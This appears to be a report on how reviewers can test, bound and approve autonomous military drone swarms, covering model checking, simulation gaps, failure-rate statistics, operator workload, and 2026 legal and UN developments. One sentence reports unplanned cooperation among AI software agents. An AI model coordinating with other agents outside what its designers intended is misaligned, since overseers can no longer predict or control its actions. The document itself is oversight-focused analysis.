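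A pause is the only one of these remedies that a military can adopt without anyone else's agreement. In the border example, suppose one side's software must get a person's approval before making a third response. If the other side started the build-up and each side answers at 1.2 times the other's level, patrols can only about double (1.2⁴ = 2.07) before the pause. The other side's software then has no further increase to answer. This works only if the opponent's software is reacting, and a pause gives the opponent time if it has decided to attack.

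For this reason, the same pause can't apply to every response. A ship's gun would be useless against an incoming missile if it had to wait for approval to fire, but the ship could still require approval before attacking whoever launched the missile. The vendor should document which responses can continue during a pause, then run two copies of its system against each other in simulation, starting with a harmless false alarm. If activity keeps rising with the pause switched on in both copies, the designer has probably failed to count one of the responses.

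## Find out how far joint behaviour can be predicted

Running two copies of a system against each other shows what happens in those runs, but a reviewer who has to approve a group of drones also needs some idea of what will happen in situations nobody has tested. This means predicting what each drone will do, what the group will achieve, and the worst the group could do. Good evidence about one of these often helps little with the others.

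### Three predictions about one search

Suppose nine drones search the valley, which the designer has divided into nine areas. Every two minutes, each drone picks an area at random and searches it. The drones exchange no messages.

Each drone picks its next area at random from nine, so nobody can predict where a particular drone will go. The operator can still predict the result of the search quite well, because after ten minutes the drones have made 45 picks in total, and the chance that they have missed any given area is (8/9)⁴⁵, or about 0.5%.

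Suppose one area contains a village, and a rule allows at most two drones over it at once. The chance that three or more drones pick that area is about 7% in each round, and the chance that this happens at least once in the five rounds is about 30%. The chance that all nine pick it is about one in 387 million per round.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this group searches any given area with 99.5% reliability, and readers could not tell from the advertisement that the group breaks the village rule in almost a third of its searches.

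Predictions that hold for one group size may also fail for another. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gives the example of simple rules that keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh is added. Engineers use the term "emergent behaviour" for a pattern in a group's behaviour that no single member's program specifies.

### Counting drones instead of tracking them

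The most thorough way to predict a group would be to list everything it can do. If eight vehicles each run one of five behaviours, the group has 5⁸ = 390,625 joint states. But if the vehicles are interchangeable, only the number running each behaviour matters, which reduces the list to 495 cases. For example, "three searching and five returning" is one case, whichever three are searching.

| Vehicles | Joint states with five behaviours each | Counts that matter if the vehicles are interchangeable |
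|---|---|---|
| 8 | 390,625 | 495 |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | 10,626 |
| 100 | About 8 × 10⁶⁹ | About 4.6 million |

The reduction in cases is smaller when the vehicles differ. If one of the eight has a damaged camera and behaves differently, the engineer has to track it separately, and the number of cases rises from 495 to 1,650. Two types of four vehicles each give 4,900 cases, and eight vehicles that all differ give the full 390,625.

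Many of the rules a reviewer cares about, such as the one for the village, depend on where the drones are, but adding positions makes the problem much harder. If each vehicle can also be in any of 100 map squares, it has 500 possible states instead of five, and even counting only how many vehicles are in each state leaves about 10¹⁷ cases for the group. Konur, Dixon and Fisher say in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* that their software can analyse models with up to about 10¹⁰ states, so this model would be ten million times too large.

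### What model checking has proved

Model checking is an automated way to search all these cases. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a rule it should obey. A program then explores every path through the model, whereas testing only samples the paths. If a path breaks the rule, the program usually prints the steps that led there. Because the program checks the model and not the drones, its result may not hold for the drones if the model is inaccurate.

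The method works only for very small groups unless it uses some form of counting. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that in one set of experiments, models close to the robots' real programs were feasible only for fewer than four robots.

Konur and colleagues used counting to analyse 100 to 500 robots that collect food and bring it to a nest. Each robot is searching, grabbing, depositing, going home or resting. The model tracks only how many robots are in each state and calculates how many should change state at each step. For example, if 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, two start grabbing. In one version with 100 to 200 robots, there was a 0.99 probability that at least ten were searching at all times after the first 2,000 seconds.

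The model moves exactly two robots because that is the average number that would find food in such a step. In a real group of 20, the number would vary by chance. No robot would find food in about 12% of these steps, and four or more would in about 13%. The model is therefore better at predicting what the group will achieve than the worst it could do, since the worst outcomes often start with an unlikely series of chance events.

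*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) covers swarms of any size by counting robots more coarsely. Its model tracks a few robots exactly and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one of them. If a rule holds in this model, it holds for every larger swarm. If it doesn't, the program looks for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more can't change whether the rule holds.

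The test case for the method was the "alpha algorithm", which is meant to keep robots together using short-range radio. A robot drives forward as long as it has enough neighbours in range. If it has too few, it turns round, and once it has enough again it makes a random left or right turn. The aim was to check whether every robot keeps regaining contact, however long the run lasts.

The program found a case in which three robots break this rule. Two head east and one heads west. The lone robot loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The cutoff was also three, which proves that the algorithm can fail in every swarm of three or more robots. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes on an ordinary computer, whereas a direct check of a group of seven ran out of time.

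This is a strong result about the worst case, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm fails. Real robots don't all drive at exactly the same speed, so a lost one might well catch up. An engineer would still want to know about the failure, because a test team could easily run the robots for weeks without seeing it.

Some behaviour appears only when a group is large enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a way to find a threshold above which every swarm has a given property. A reviewer should ask for this threshold as well as a maximum group size. If a property is proved only for groups of at least seven drones, the proof no longer covers a group of nine that loses three.

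### Which assumptions fail in combat

Researchers have since extended these proofs to swarms with random behaviour and to faults that they inject deliberately. The earlier proofs still rest on assumptions that often wouldn't hold on a battlefield.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| All members are identical | Both counting methods | Damage, a missed software update or a second supplier |
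| Members don't have to avoid collisions | Both counting methods | Any real group flying close together |
| The modeller can put a number on each chance, such as that of finding an object | Konur and colleagues | Smoke, bad weather or an enemy who hides |
| The area is a small grid, and a robot that leaves one side reappears on the other | Kouvaros and Lomuscio | A real boundary, where many of the important rules apply |
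| All members update in step | Kouvaros and Lomuscio | Radios that deliver messages late or not at all |

A model that omits collision avoidance can leave out most of what robots do. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* that five simulated robots in a small room were avoiding something more often than they were doing their work.

A learned group policy may have no fixed list of behaviours to count, because its neural network turns a continuous stream of readings into commands. An engineer can sort the network's outputs into a few categories, but these could hide cases where a tiny change in the input reverses the decision. Researchers can prove limits on the output of a single small network for a limited range of inputs. In a group, each drone's output also changes what the other drones sense, so the work needed for a proof grows quickly.

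A vendor with a learned policy will therefore depend mostly on simulation and flight tests, though it can still use model checking on the run-time monitor.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can include collisions, positions and sensor noise, and can run thousands of flights overnight. Engineers also do much of their design work in simulators. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, reports that they often develop swarm programs by trial and error. If they keep changing a program until the group works in the simulator, the simulator's results will probably overstate how well the group will work in real flights.

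Abeywickrama and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real behaviour with five robots that fetch and carry items in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square. Robots were not allowed in a zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could be in the buffer around it. The team did ten runs of a detailed simulation that used the same code as the robots, then five runs with the real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds.

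| Average time per run | Simulation | Real robots | Real time as a multiple of simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot was in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
| One robot was in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |
| More than one robot was in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the robots would block the exit, but underestimated how long they would block it. A simpler simulation, which the team ran 1,000 times, also showed them entering the forbidden zone. This is not surprising, because the robots wandered at random and had not been told to avoid the exit. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon and programming the robots to stay away from it.

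The largest gap was for the event that needed two robots in the same place at once. This may be a coincidence, since the robots' paths were random and there were only five real runs. The cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues say the differences might shrink over many more runs, but that real tests cost too much to find out. A reviewer therefore can't multiply another vendor's simulated figures by four to get the real ones.

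A better approach is to have the vendor fly some of its simulated scenarios and compare the results rule by rule, especially for rules that involve several drones. The vendor should write down its predictions before the flights, because it is easy to adjust a simulator afterwards until it reproduces what happened.

Depending on its wording, a rule can also allow different behaviour when the group changes size. Another cloakroom rule was that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area. In a group of five, one robot standing still there breaks the rule. In a group of 50, four may stand still, and all four could be in front of the fire exit.

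### What the British field trials report

The UK has run several trials of military swarms, the latest under a programme of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation. Forces News quotes a minister saying that the first phase, which developed a "software defined swarm testbed", finished in April 2026. According to Dstl, the testbed has eight uncrewed aircraft, and the Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with it. BlueBear, which belongs to Saab, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing versions.

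Soldiers from Australia, the UK and the US also tested swarms on Salisbury Plain in 2026. An Australian drone operator describes the software as "pretty simple" in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). The drones flew to a location, divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* calls the exchange of data between the three countries' swarms the exercise's biggest achievement.

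Sharing data between countries is useful, but it makes the combined group harder to predict. If 24 interchangeable drones can each do one of five behaviours, there are 20,475 possible counts of how many drones are doing each. If the 24 are made up of three different types, with eight drones of each type, there are about 121 million.

The number of aircraft in these trials has not grown steadily. Airscope's *Swarming drones concept flies closer to reality* reports an earlier Dstl trial with 20 drones, then the largest of its kind in the UK. The British Army says another trial proved that one person can fly six. The new test bed has more than six drones but fewer than 20, though eight weeks of use by soldiers should reveal more faults than a single demonstration.

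Dstl calls the experiments a success, but its account does not give the number of flights, failures or operator interventions, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate. A reviewer with access should also ask what counted as a failure, whether the team decided this before the flights, and which software version each flight used.

Combat experience can't yet fill the gap. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, says that Ukraine's forces have not used swarms on any meaningful scale. It describes current technology as one operator controlling many vehicles. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that swarms are already a "battlefield staple" there, though the two accounts may be based on different definitions of "swarm".

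### How much a clean record proves

If a group's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it flies *n* times without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 200 clean flights, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. A group that really failed in 1.5% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 200 without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the group fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, the vendor needs about 3,000 clean flights.

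| Clean flights | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 1,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 |
| 80 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 flights in total for the same bound of 1 in 1,000. A vendor might be tempted to explain the failure away and leave it out, so the reviewer should insist on a definition of failure written before the tests.

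The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the British group had flown twice every working day for eight weeks, it would have made 80 group flights, or 640 flights by single aircraft. Using 640 would give a bound of about 0.5% instead of 3.7%. But the eight aircraft in a flight use the same software, fly in the same weather and are affected by each other's mistakes, so for a question about the group they count as one run.

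The bound also applies only to the conditions of the tests. Suppose all 200 test flights were in dry weather, but 10% of real missions take place in heavy rain. The group could fail on every mission in heavy rain, giving an overall failure rate of about 10%, and still have a clean test record. The reviewer should compare the mix of conditions in the tests with the mix expected in use, and treat the group's performance in any untested condition as unknown.

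Simulated flights don't lower the bound for the real group. A vendor with 200 clean real flights and 100,000 clean simulated ones has shown that the simulated group almost never fails, but the real group may still fail in 1.5% of flights. Statistical model checking has the same limit, because it estimates probabilities from a random sample of a model's runs. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* uses it alongside exhaustive checking to study flying vehicles that search for a target at an unknown location.

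Finally, the reviewer needs a separate count for each kind of failure. A group might miss part of the valley in ten of its 200 flights but never cross the boundary. It would then have a clean record on boundary crossings, with a bound of 1.5%, but a rather poor record on searching.

### Updates and enemies restart the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Suppose a test team flies the group ten times a day, 20 days a month, and the vendor updates the software every month. Each version gets 200 flights. If the count restarts with each update, the bound never falls below 1.5%, however many years the programme lasts.

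Restarting from zero is sometimes too strict. If an update changes only the colour of a warning on the operator's screen, the earlier flights remain good evidence about how the drones divide a search. The vendor can support the claim that they do by replaying old flight logs through the new version. Replaying logs works less well for a retrained neural network, because training can change its response to almost any input.

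Test flights are a less reliable guide to failures when an enemy can deliberately cause them, and more flights can't fix this. Suppose the group fails only when a truck parks beside a certain kind of fence, which happens by chance in 1 of 10,000 flights. Then 3,000 test flights have a 74% chance of missing the fault. That might be acceptable if trucks parked there only by chance, but an enemy who discovers the fault can park one there every time.

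The reviewer should therefore also want a test in which a skilled team tries to make the group of weapons fail. The results show how long each fault took to find and whether later faults were harder to find, but they don't give a failure rate. The group isn't ready if the team is still finding a new fault every day when the test ends.

### The dispute over emergent behaviour

Some military engineers want to make more use of emergent behaviour. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, Byrnes and Olson, two officers in a US Air Force flight test squadron, propose "emergent function weapons", which only work because many simple devices interact. They compare such weapons to ants, since a few ants wander about but several hundred may organise themselves. In one of their examples, thousands of small unarmed sensors drift towards whatever they detect, and the places where they gather form a map.

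The devices could be cheap, and nobody would have to plan each one's route. An enemy who captured one would learn little, because it would hold mostly unlabelled numbers that engineers had tuned in a laboratory.

Byrnes and Olson acknowledge that a weapon's performance is "only apparent at runtime", meaning when the devices run together in reality or in simulation. They expect even successful designs to work in some environments and not others, and to need continual adjustment. Each adjustment may restart the count of clean flights. The reviewer would also have to interpret the same unlabelled numbers as the enemy, and couldn't use a test with five devices to study behaviour that appears only with 500.

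Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that a group can be more reliable when its members are less predictable. He offers no measurements, but the random search of the valley shows how this could work. If three of the nine drones crashed before the search started, the other six would still have only a 2.9% chance of missing any given area in ten minutes. If each drone were instead assigned one area and could not be reassigned, three areas would go unsearched.

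However, a group that reliably completes its mission may still cause unlawful harm. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) make a similar distinction for robot swarms in general, saying that the designer has to ensure both that the swarm achieves its task and that it does nothing else undesirable. In the valley, these aims conflict. Doubling the group to 18 drones cuts the chance of missing an area to about 1 in 40,000, but raises the chance of breaking the village rule from 30% to 86%.

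Trusilo accepts that supporters and opponents of swarms can both be right, depending on whether they assess the individual drones or the whole swarm. That is fair, but it leaves out the worst the swarm could do, which we can't learn by studying a typical drone or a typical mission.

The work on the alpha algorithm shows that researchers can settle some questions about a swarm of any size. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore goes too far in claiming that the collective behaviour of swarms "cannot be validated and verified", and that using them may violate international law as a result. But the robots in the alpha algorithm proof moved on a grid of 25 squares, which is much simpler than the conditions an armed group would face in combat.

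In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) argues that robots modelled on natural swarms inherit the risks of those swarms as well as their advantages. His evidence comes mostly from military and technical documents, not tests. Engineers don't have to copy everything in nature, and they can give drones safeguards that animals in a swarm can't have, such as a veto layer.

Groups can cooperate without anyone designing them to. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported unplanned cooperation among software agents. Those agents were not weapons, but the finding is a reason to look for unplanned cooperation among autonomous weapons too.

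A designer can avoid part of the dispute by separating the rules that each drone can obey alone from those that depend on the others. "Stay inside the approved area" is a rule each drone can obey alone. If every drone's veto layer enforces it correctly, the whole group obeys it, whatever patterns emerge and however many drones take part. But a drone can't obey the village rule without knowing where the others are.

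Sometimes the designer can turn a rule for the group into rules for individual drones. For example, the designer could decide before take-off that only drones 1 and 2 may ever enter the village's area. No more than two can then be there at once, even if every radio fails. This makes the search worse, because two drones that still choose at random have a 31% chance of missing the village in ten minutes. The designer can fix this by sending drone 1 there at a set time, which also makes that part of the search easier to predict.

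## Set the limits of use and decide whether to approve

A group of drones remains partly unpredictable even after proofs, simulations and test flights. Operating limits restrict the harm that unpredictable behavior can do. They set the area, time and conditions in which a military may use the weapon, the number of machines it may deploy and the types of target it may attack. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that government experts at the UN recommended limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations in 2023.

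### Limits on area and time

A drone flying at 20 metres a second can travel 36 kilometres in 30 minutes. If that flight time is its only limit, it could come down anywhere in a circle of about 4,000 square kilometres. A tailwind of 5 metres a second would extend its reach downwind to 45 kilometres.

An area limit is much tighter, but it fails when the drone's measured position is wrong. A time limit still works then, because a clock needs no outside signal. A designer can combine the two, for example by allowing 30 minutes inside the area but only one minute after the drone detects that it has lost its position. If the drone does detect the loss, it then travels at most 1.2 kilometres in still air before it has to stop or land.

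For a group, the area limit is usually a single volume of airspace for other pilots to avoid, like the "box" that planners used for the 103 Perdix drones.

The margin the drones need to stop takes up much of a small box, so the vendor has a reason to shrink the margin. The approval should therefore state both the margin and the box.

The box also doesn't restrict what the drones do inside it, so all 103 could gather over one house without breaking the rule. If that matters, the approval needs another limit, such as the rule that allows at most two drones over the village.

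### How limits make up for a poor prediction

Suppose the recognition software wrongly labels one in 1,000 farm vehicles as military, and nobody can predict which ones. The reviewer can't change that rate, but can change how many farm vehicles the group encounters.

| Limits | Farm vehicles encountered | Expected wrong labels | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads in the valley, for two hours | 800 | 0.8 | 55% |
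| All roads, for 30 minutes | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Forest tracks only, for 30 minutes | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

The same software is more than 50 times less likely to make a mistake under the tightest limits than under the loosest. But someone has to count the traffic first, and the count can be wrong on a market day or when people flee along the forest tracks.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the software misidentifies one local model of tractor every time, and 20 of those tractors work in the valley, the average error rate can't be used to predict how many mistakes it will make there. The vendor should therefore test the software on vehicles from the planned area before anyone relies on a table like this one.

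### Limits on numbers and target types

Limiting the number of drones restricts how often a shared fault can repeat. Limiting the number of actions per approval can restrict it further. For example, a group might have to hold fire after one engagement until a person has examined the result. A software fault would then cause one wrong engagement before the check, instead of one for each drone. The limit has to apply to the whole group, and it can fail if the group splits and each part starts its own count.

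Limits on target types are the weakest kind, because they depend on the same recognition software that misidentifies targets. Restricting Patriot to missile targets didn't protect the aircraft that it misclassified as missiles.

Some types of target still carry less risk than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a lawful target only while it is being used to carry soldiers, and it may look the same afterwards. A tank's status rarely changes, although its crew can surrender.

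The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A reviewer can adopt this restriction without waiting for a treaty.

The approval should cover only the conditions in which the group has been tested. If the group has flown only in daylight and dry weather, the approval should be limited to those conditions and specify who checks the forecast.

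### Test whether supervision is real

Many approvals also depend on a person who supervises the group. Suppose eight vehicles each need a decision from the same operator once a minute, and each decision takes 15 seconds. The operator would then have 120 seconds of work every minute, twice the time available.

Fewer vehicles can also be too many, because requests bunch together. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 15 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives these waits:

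| Vehicles | Work per minute | Average wait before the operator starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| 4 | 60 seconds | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 120 seconds | Keeps growing, with 40 requests waiting after ten minutes |

With three vehicles, an answer takes 37.5 seconds on average, including the time to decide. A truck moving at 15 metres a second travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the operator may be judging an outdated scene.

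An overloaded operator may spend less time on each request, approve several at once or let some expire. The reviewer should find out what the drone does when a request expires. If it holds fire, the overload only delays the mission. If it goes ahead unless the operator objects, the software is making most of the decisions, even though a person is at the screen.

Testers can directly measure how well operators supervise the software by hiding wrong proposals among correct ones. For example, they might give an operator 200 proposals to track a vehicle, 20 of which label a farm truck as military. If the operator approves 12 of those 20, the confirmation step catches only 40% of the mistakes. The testers should repeat this at the busiest rate the vendor expects and again after several quiet hours, since bored operators miss mistakes. They should also cut the video for some requests to check whether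 operators refuse when they don't have enough information to judge.

US doctrine may be moving towards looser supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting guide that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to the guide, systems in which a person initiates actions will give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the guide describes a possible future and the official was describing current practice.

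### One person and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can supervise a large group comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of drones and small ground vehicles at US Army urban training sites. Julie Adams and colleagues reported on its final field exercise, held in 2021, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They used sensors worn by the swarm's commander to estimate five components of workload: thinking, seeing, hearing, speaking and physical effort.

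The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on real missions. The result is encouraging, although it comes from one team's trained commander using that team's own system. Completing a mission also doesn't show that the commander noticed everything that went wrong.

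The commander could send part of the swarm to investigate a building, for example, and the software would assign the robots and plan their routes. The commander didn't drive the robots or approve each one's actions. Adams has compared the job to a quarterback's, picking a play and making small adjustments to it. The exercise involved no live weapons, so nobody had to judge whether a real attack would be lawful.

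The number of robots therefore matters less than how often they need a person and for what. If 100 vehicles each need one 15-second decision an hour, the operator has 25 minutes of work an hour, but if each needs one a minute, the operator has 25 minutes of work every minute. A vendor who cites OFFSET to justify one operator for 100 armed drones should show that its operators would make the same kind of decision as the OFFSET commander. The study offers little support if they would instead approve individual targets.

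### Weapon reviews under Article 36

The law already requires many states to examine a weapon before they use it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Campaigners and governments broadly agree that this duty covers autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, cited the duty in a statement to the UN talks in March.

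The article doesn't specify a method or a pass mark, or require states to publish the result. It also binds only states that have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't joined, though it reviews weapons under its own policy.

The reviewer asks whether users can direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. When weapons operate as a group, the answer may depend on how they coordinate. Nine drones that each recognise tanks well can still cause unlawful harm if they pass on a false report. The reviewer therefore has to examine how the drones coordinate, as well as the drone and its warhead, because the military will use them as a group.

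It is less clear when software makes an old weapon "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons if a modification changes their function. By that standard, an update that lets drones swap targets with each other probably needs a review, even if the aircraft doesn't change.

Legal reviewers can work through particular cases using a field manual from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the manual as a catalogue of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with guiding legal questions for each.

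### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous functions as well as autonomous ones, including those on armed vehicles that people operate remotely. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures.

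The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every engagement. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Realistic tests must include an enemy who adapts. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not choose targets that no operator had selected.

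Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship or base against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Garamone (2023) adds in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

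The 2023 revision of the directive changed the process more than the limits. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new restrictions.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it isn't clear from public sources whether the Pentagon has since issued it. A reviewer should confirm which edition is in force, and an approval should name the edition it followed.

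### What governments agreed in September 2026

After three years of work, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons (final report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text isn't binding.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a few days later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure that use complies with the law of armed conflict, and that it lists measures to reduce risk over the weapon's lifetime. These are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's "use and anticipated effects" in different circumstances.

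According to the ICRC, the July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains none of these requirements, and that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text by insisting on changes.

Some of the drafting problems were real. In one United Nations transcript, a delegation said that the terms had separate technical meanings. It wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. In another transcript, a different delegation argued that the law requires a judgement beforehand but not perfect prediction. That is right, but a commander can't make that judgement without some evidence of what the group will do. A reviewer therefore still has to ask for predictions, even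 though the September text no longer includes the word.

The text's definition may also affect which systems count as autonomous weapons. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded two understandings, which the United Nations transcribed. The first is that the definition covers what a system is capable of doing, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. The second is that a system falls within the definition if its users specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects to engage. If the users have picked out a particular formation, that counts as a "specific group of targets", which the text treats differently.

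Suppose one operator tells a group to track the three trucks on the bridge, and another tells it to track any military truck in the valley. In an armed system, the second order would leave the choice of target to the software. A drone that normally asks for confirmation but can also attack without it would probably count as an autonomous weapon too, because the definition depends on what the system can do. Vendors who describe such a drone as "human in the loop" should have to explain the setting that lets it attack without confirmation.

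Türkiye said before the adoption that the references to control don't require constant direct human control and create no new legal standards. A reviewer can therefore expect governments to interpret the same words differently.

### The November conference and the arguments for a treaty

States met again in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, at the five-yearly review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews reports that the government experts received a new mandate to continue developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

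Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a majority could not adopt the rules over those objections.

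The United States argues that existing law is enough and prefers national guidelines. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that these weapons could reduce harm. Russia supported further talks, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that it dragged out the November negotiations.

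According to Anews, the ICRC wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. Austria argued in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

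The argument for relying on existing law has some merit, because the law already forbids attacks that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A reviewer can therefore reject a weapon today without a new treaty. But the law sets no numerical standard for how predictable a weapon must be, so two states could test the same group of drones, find the same 1.5% failure rate, and reach opposite decisions about whether to approve them.

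A ban on unpredictable weapons would need to specify what has to be predictable. For example, each of the nine drones that search the valley at random is unpredictable, but how much the group searches is fairly predictable. A treaty that said only "unpredictable" could ban that group or allow it, depending on who applied it. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply, because a reviewer could check the target profiles.

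### Refuse, or approve with conditions

A reviewer can approve some uses and not others. If a group is ready to search and track but not to use force, the approval can require a physical lock on the weapon or an inert payload. Below is an example of limits for the nine drones in the valley, approved only for searching and tracking.

| Limit | Value | What it makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The valley without the village, with a 100-metre margin | Nobody can predict each drone's path |
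| Time | 30 minutes, or one minute after a drone loses its position | The area limit fails when the position is wrong |
| Number | Nine drones, which go home if fewer than five remain in contact | The tests didn't cover smaller groups |
| Target types | Tracked armoured vehicles, never people | The software confuses military and farm trucks |
| Conditions | Daylight, no rain, and wind below the highest in the tests | The group's behaviour in other weather is unknown |
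| Supervision | One operator for at most two drones that ask for decisions every minute | Requests queue up |

Each limit needs somebody or something to enforce it, so it must state a condition that can be checked during a mission. A commander can check "Use only if an observer has watched the area for ten minutes within the past hour and counted no civilians," but "Use only where civilians are unlikely" is too vague to check.

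Some faults are too serious for conditions. A reviewer should refuse approval for the use of force if:

- nobody can explain which decisions the software makes once the weapon is in flight
- the weapon's effects in the planned use can't be limited as the law requires
- the operator can't refuse in time, or approves most of the wrong proposals in a test
- a single failure, such as a wrong position, disables every limit at once
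- the vendor won't provide the records needed to investigate a mistake.

The vendor may reply that the military needs the weapon urgently and that the old one is worse. That can be a good argument, and the reviewer should compare the two under the same conditions. If a commander accepts the extra risk, the approval should name that commander and expire after a few months, so that an emergency measure doesn't become permanent by default. An expiry date also lets the reviewer consider any new edition of Directive 3000.09 or whatever the UN talks produce in 2028.

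### Records that show who or what chose an action

After an accident, investigators need to follow an action back through the machine and the group to the people involved. Suppose they want to know why drone 5 flew over the village at 10:04. With good records, they could work backwards like this:

1. Drone 5's log shows that it was following the truck, which had driven into the village.
2. The group's messages show that drone 5 took over the truck at 10:01, when drone 3's camera failed.
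3. The recording of the operator's screen shows that the operator had approved drone 3 for the task at 9:50, and that no notice of the swap appeared.
4. The mission file shows that the person who drew the map had left the village inside the approved area.
5. The software's change history shows that the latest update had removed the notice, and who approved the update.

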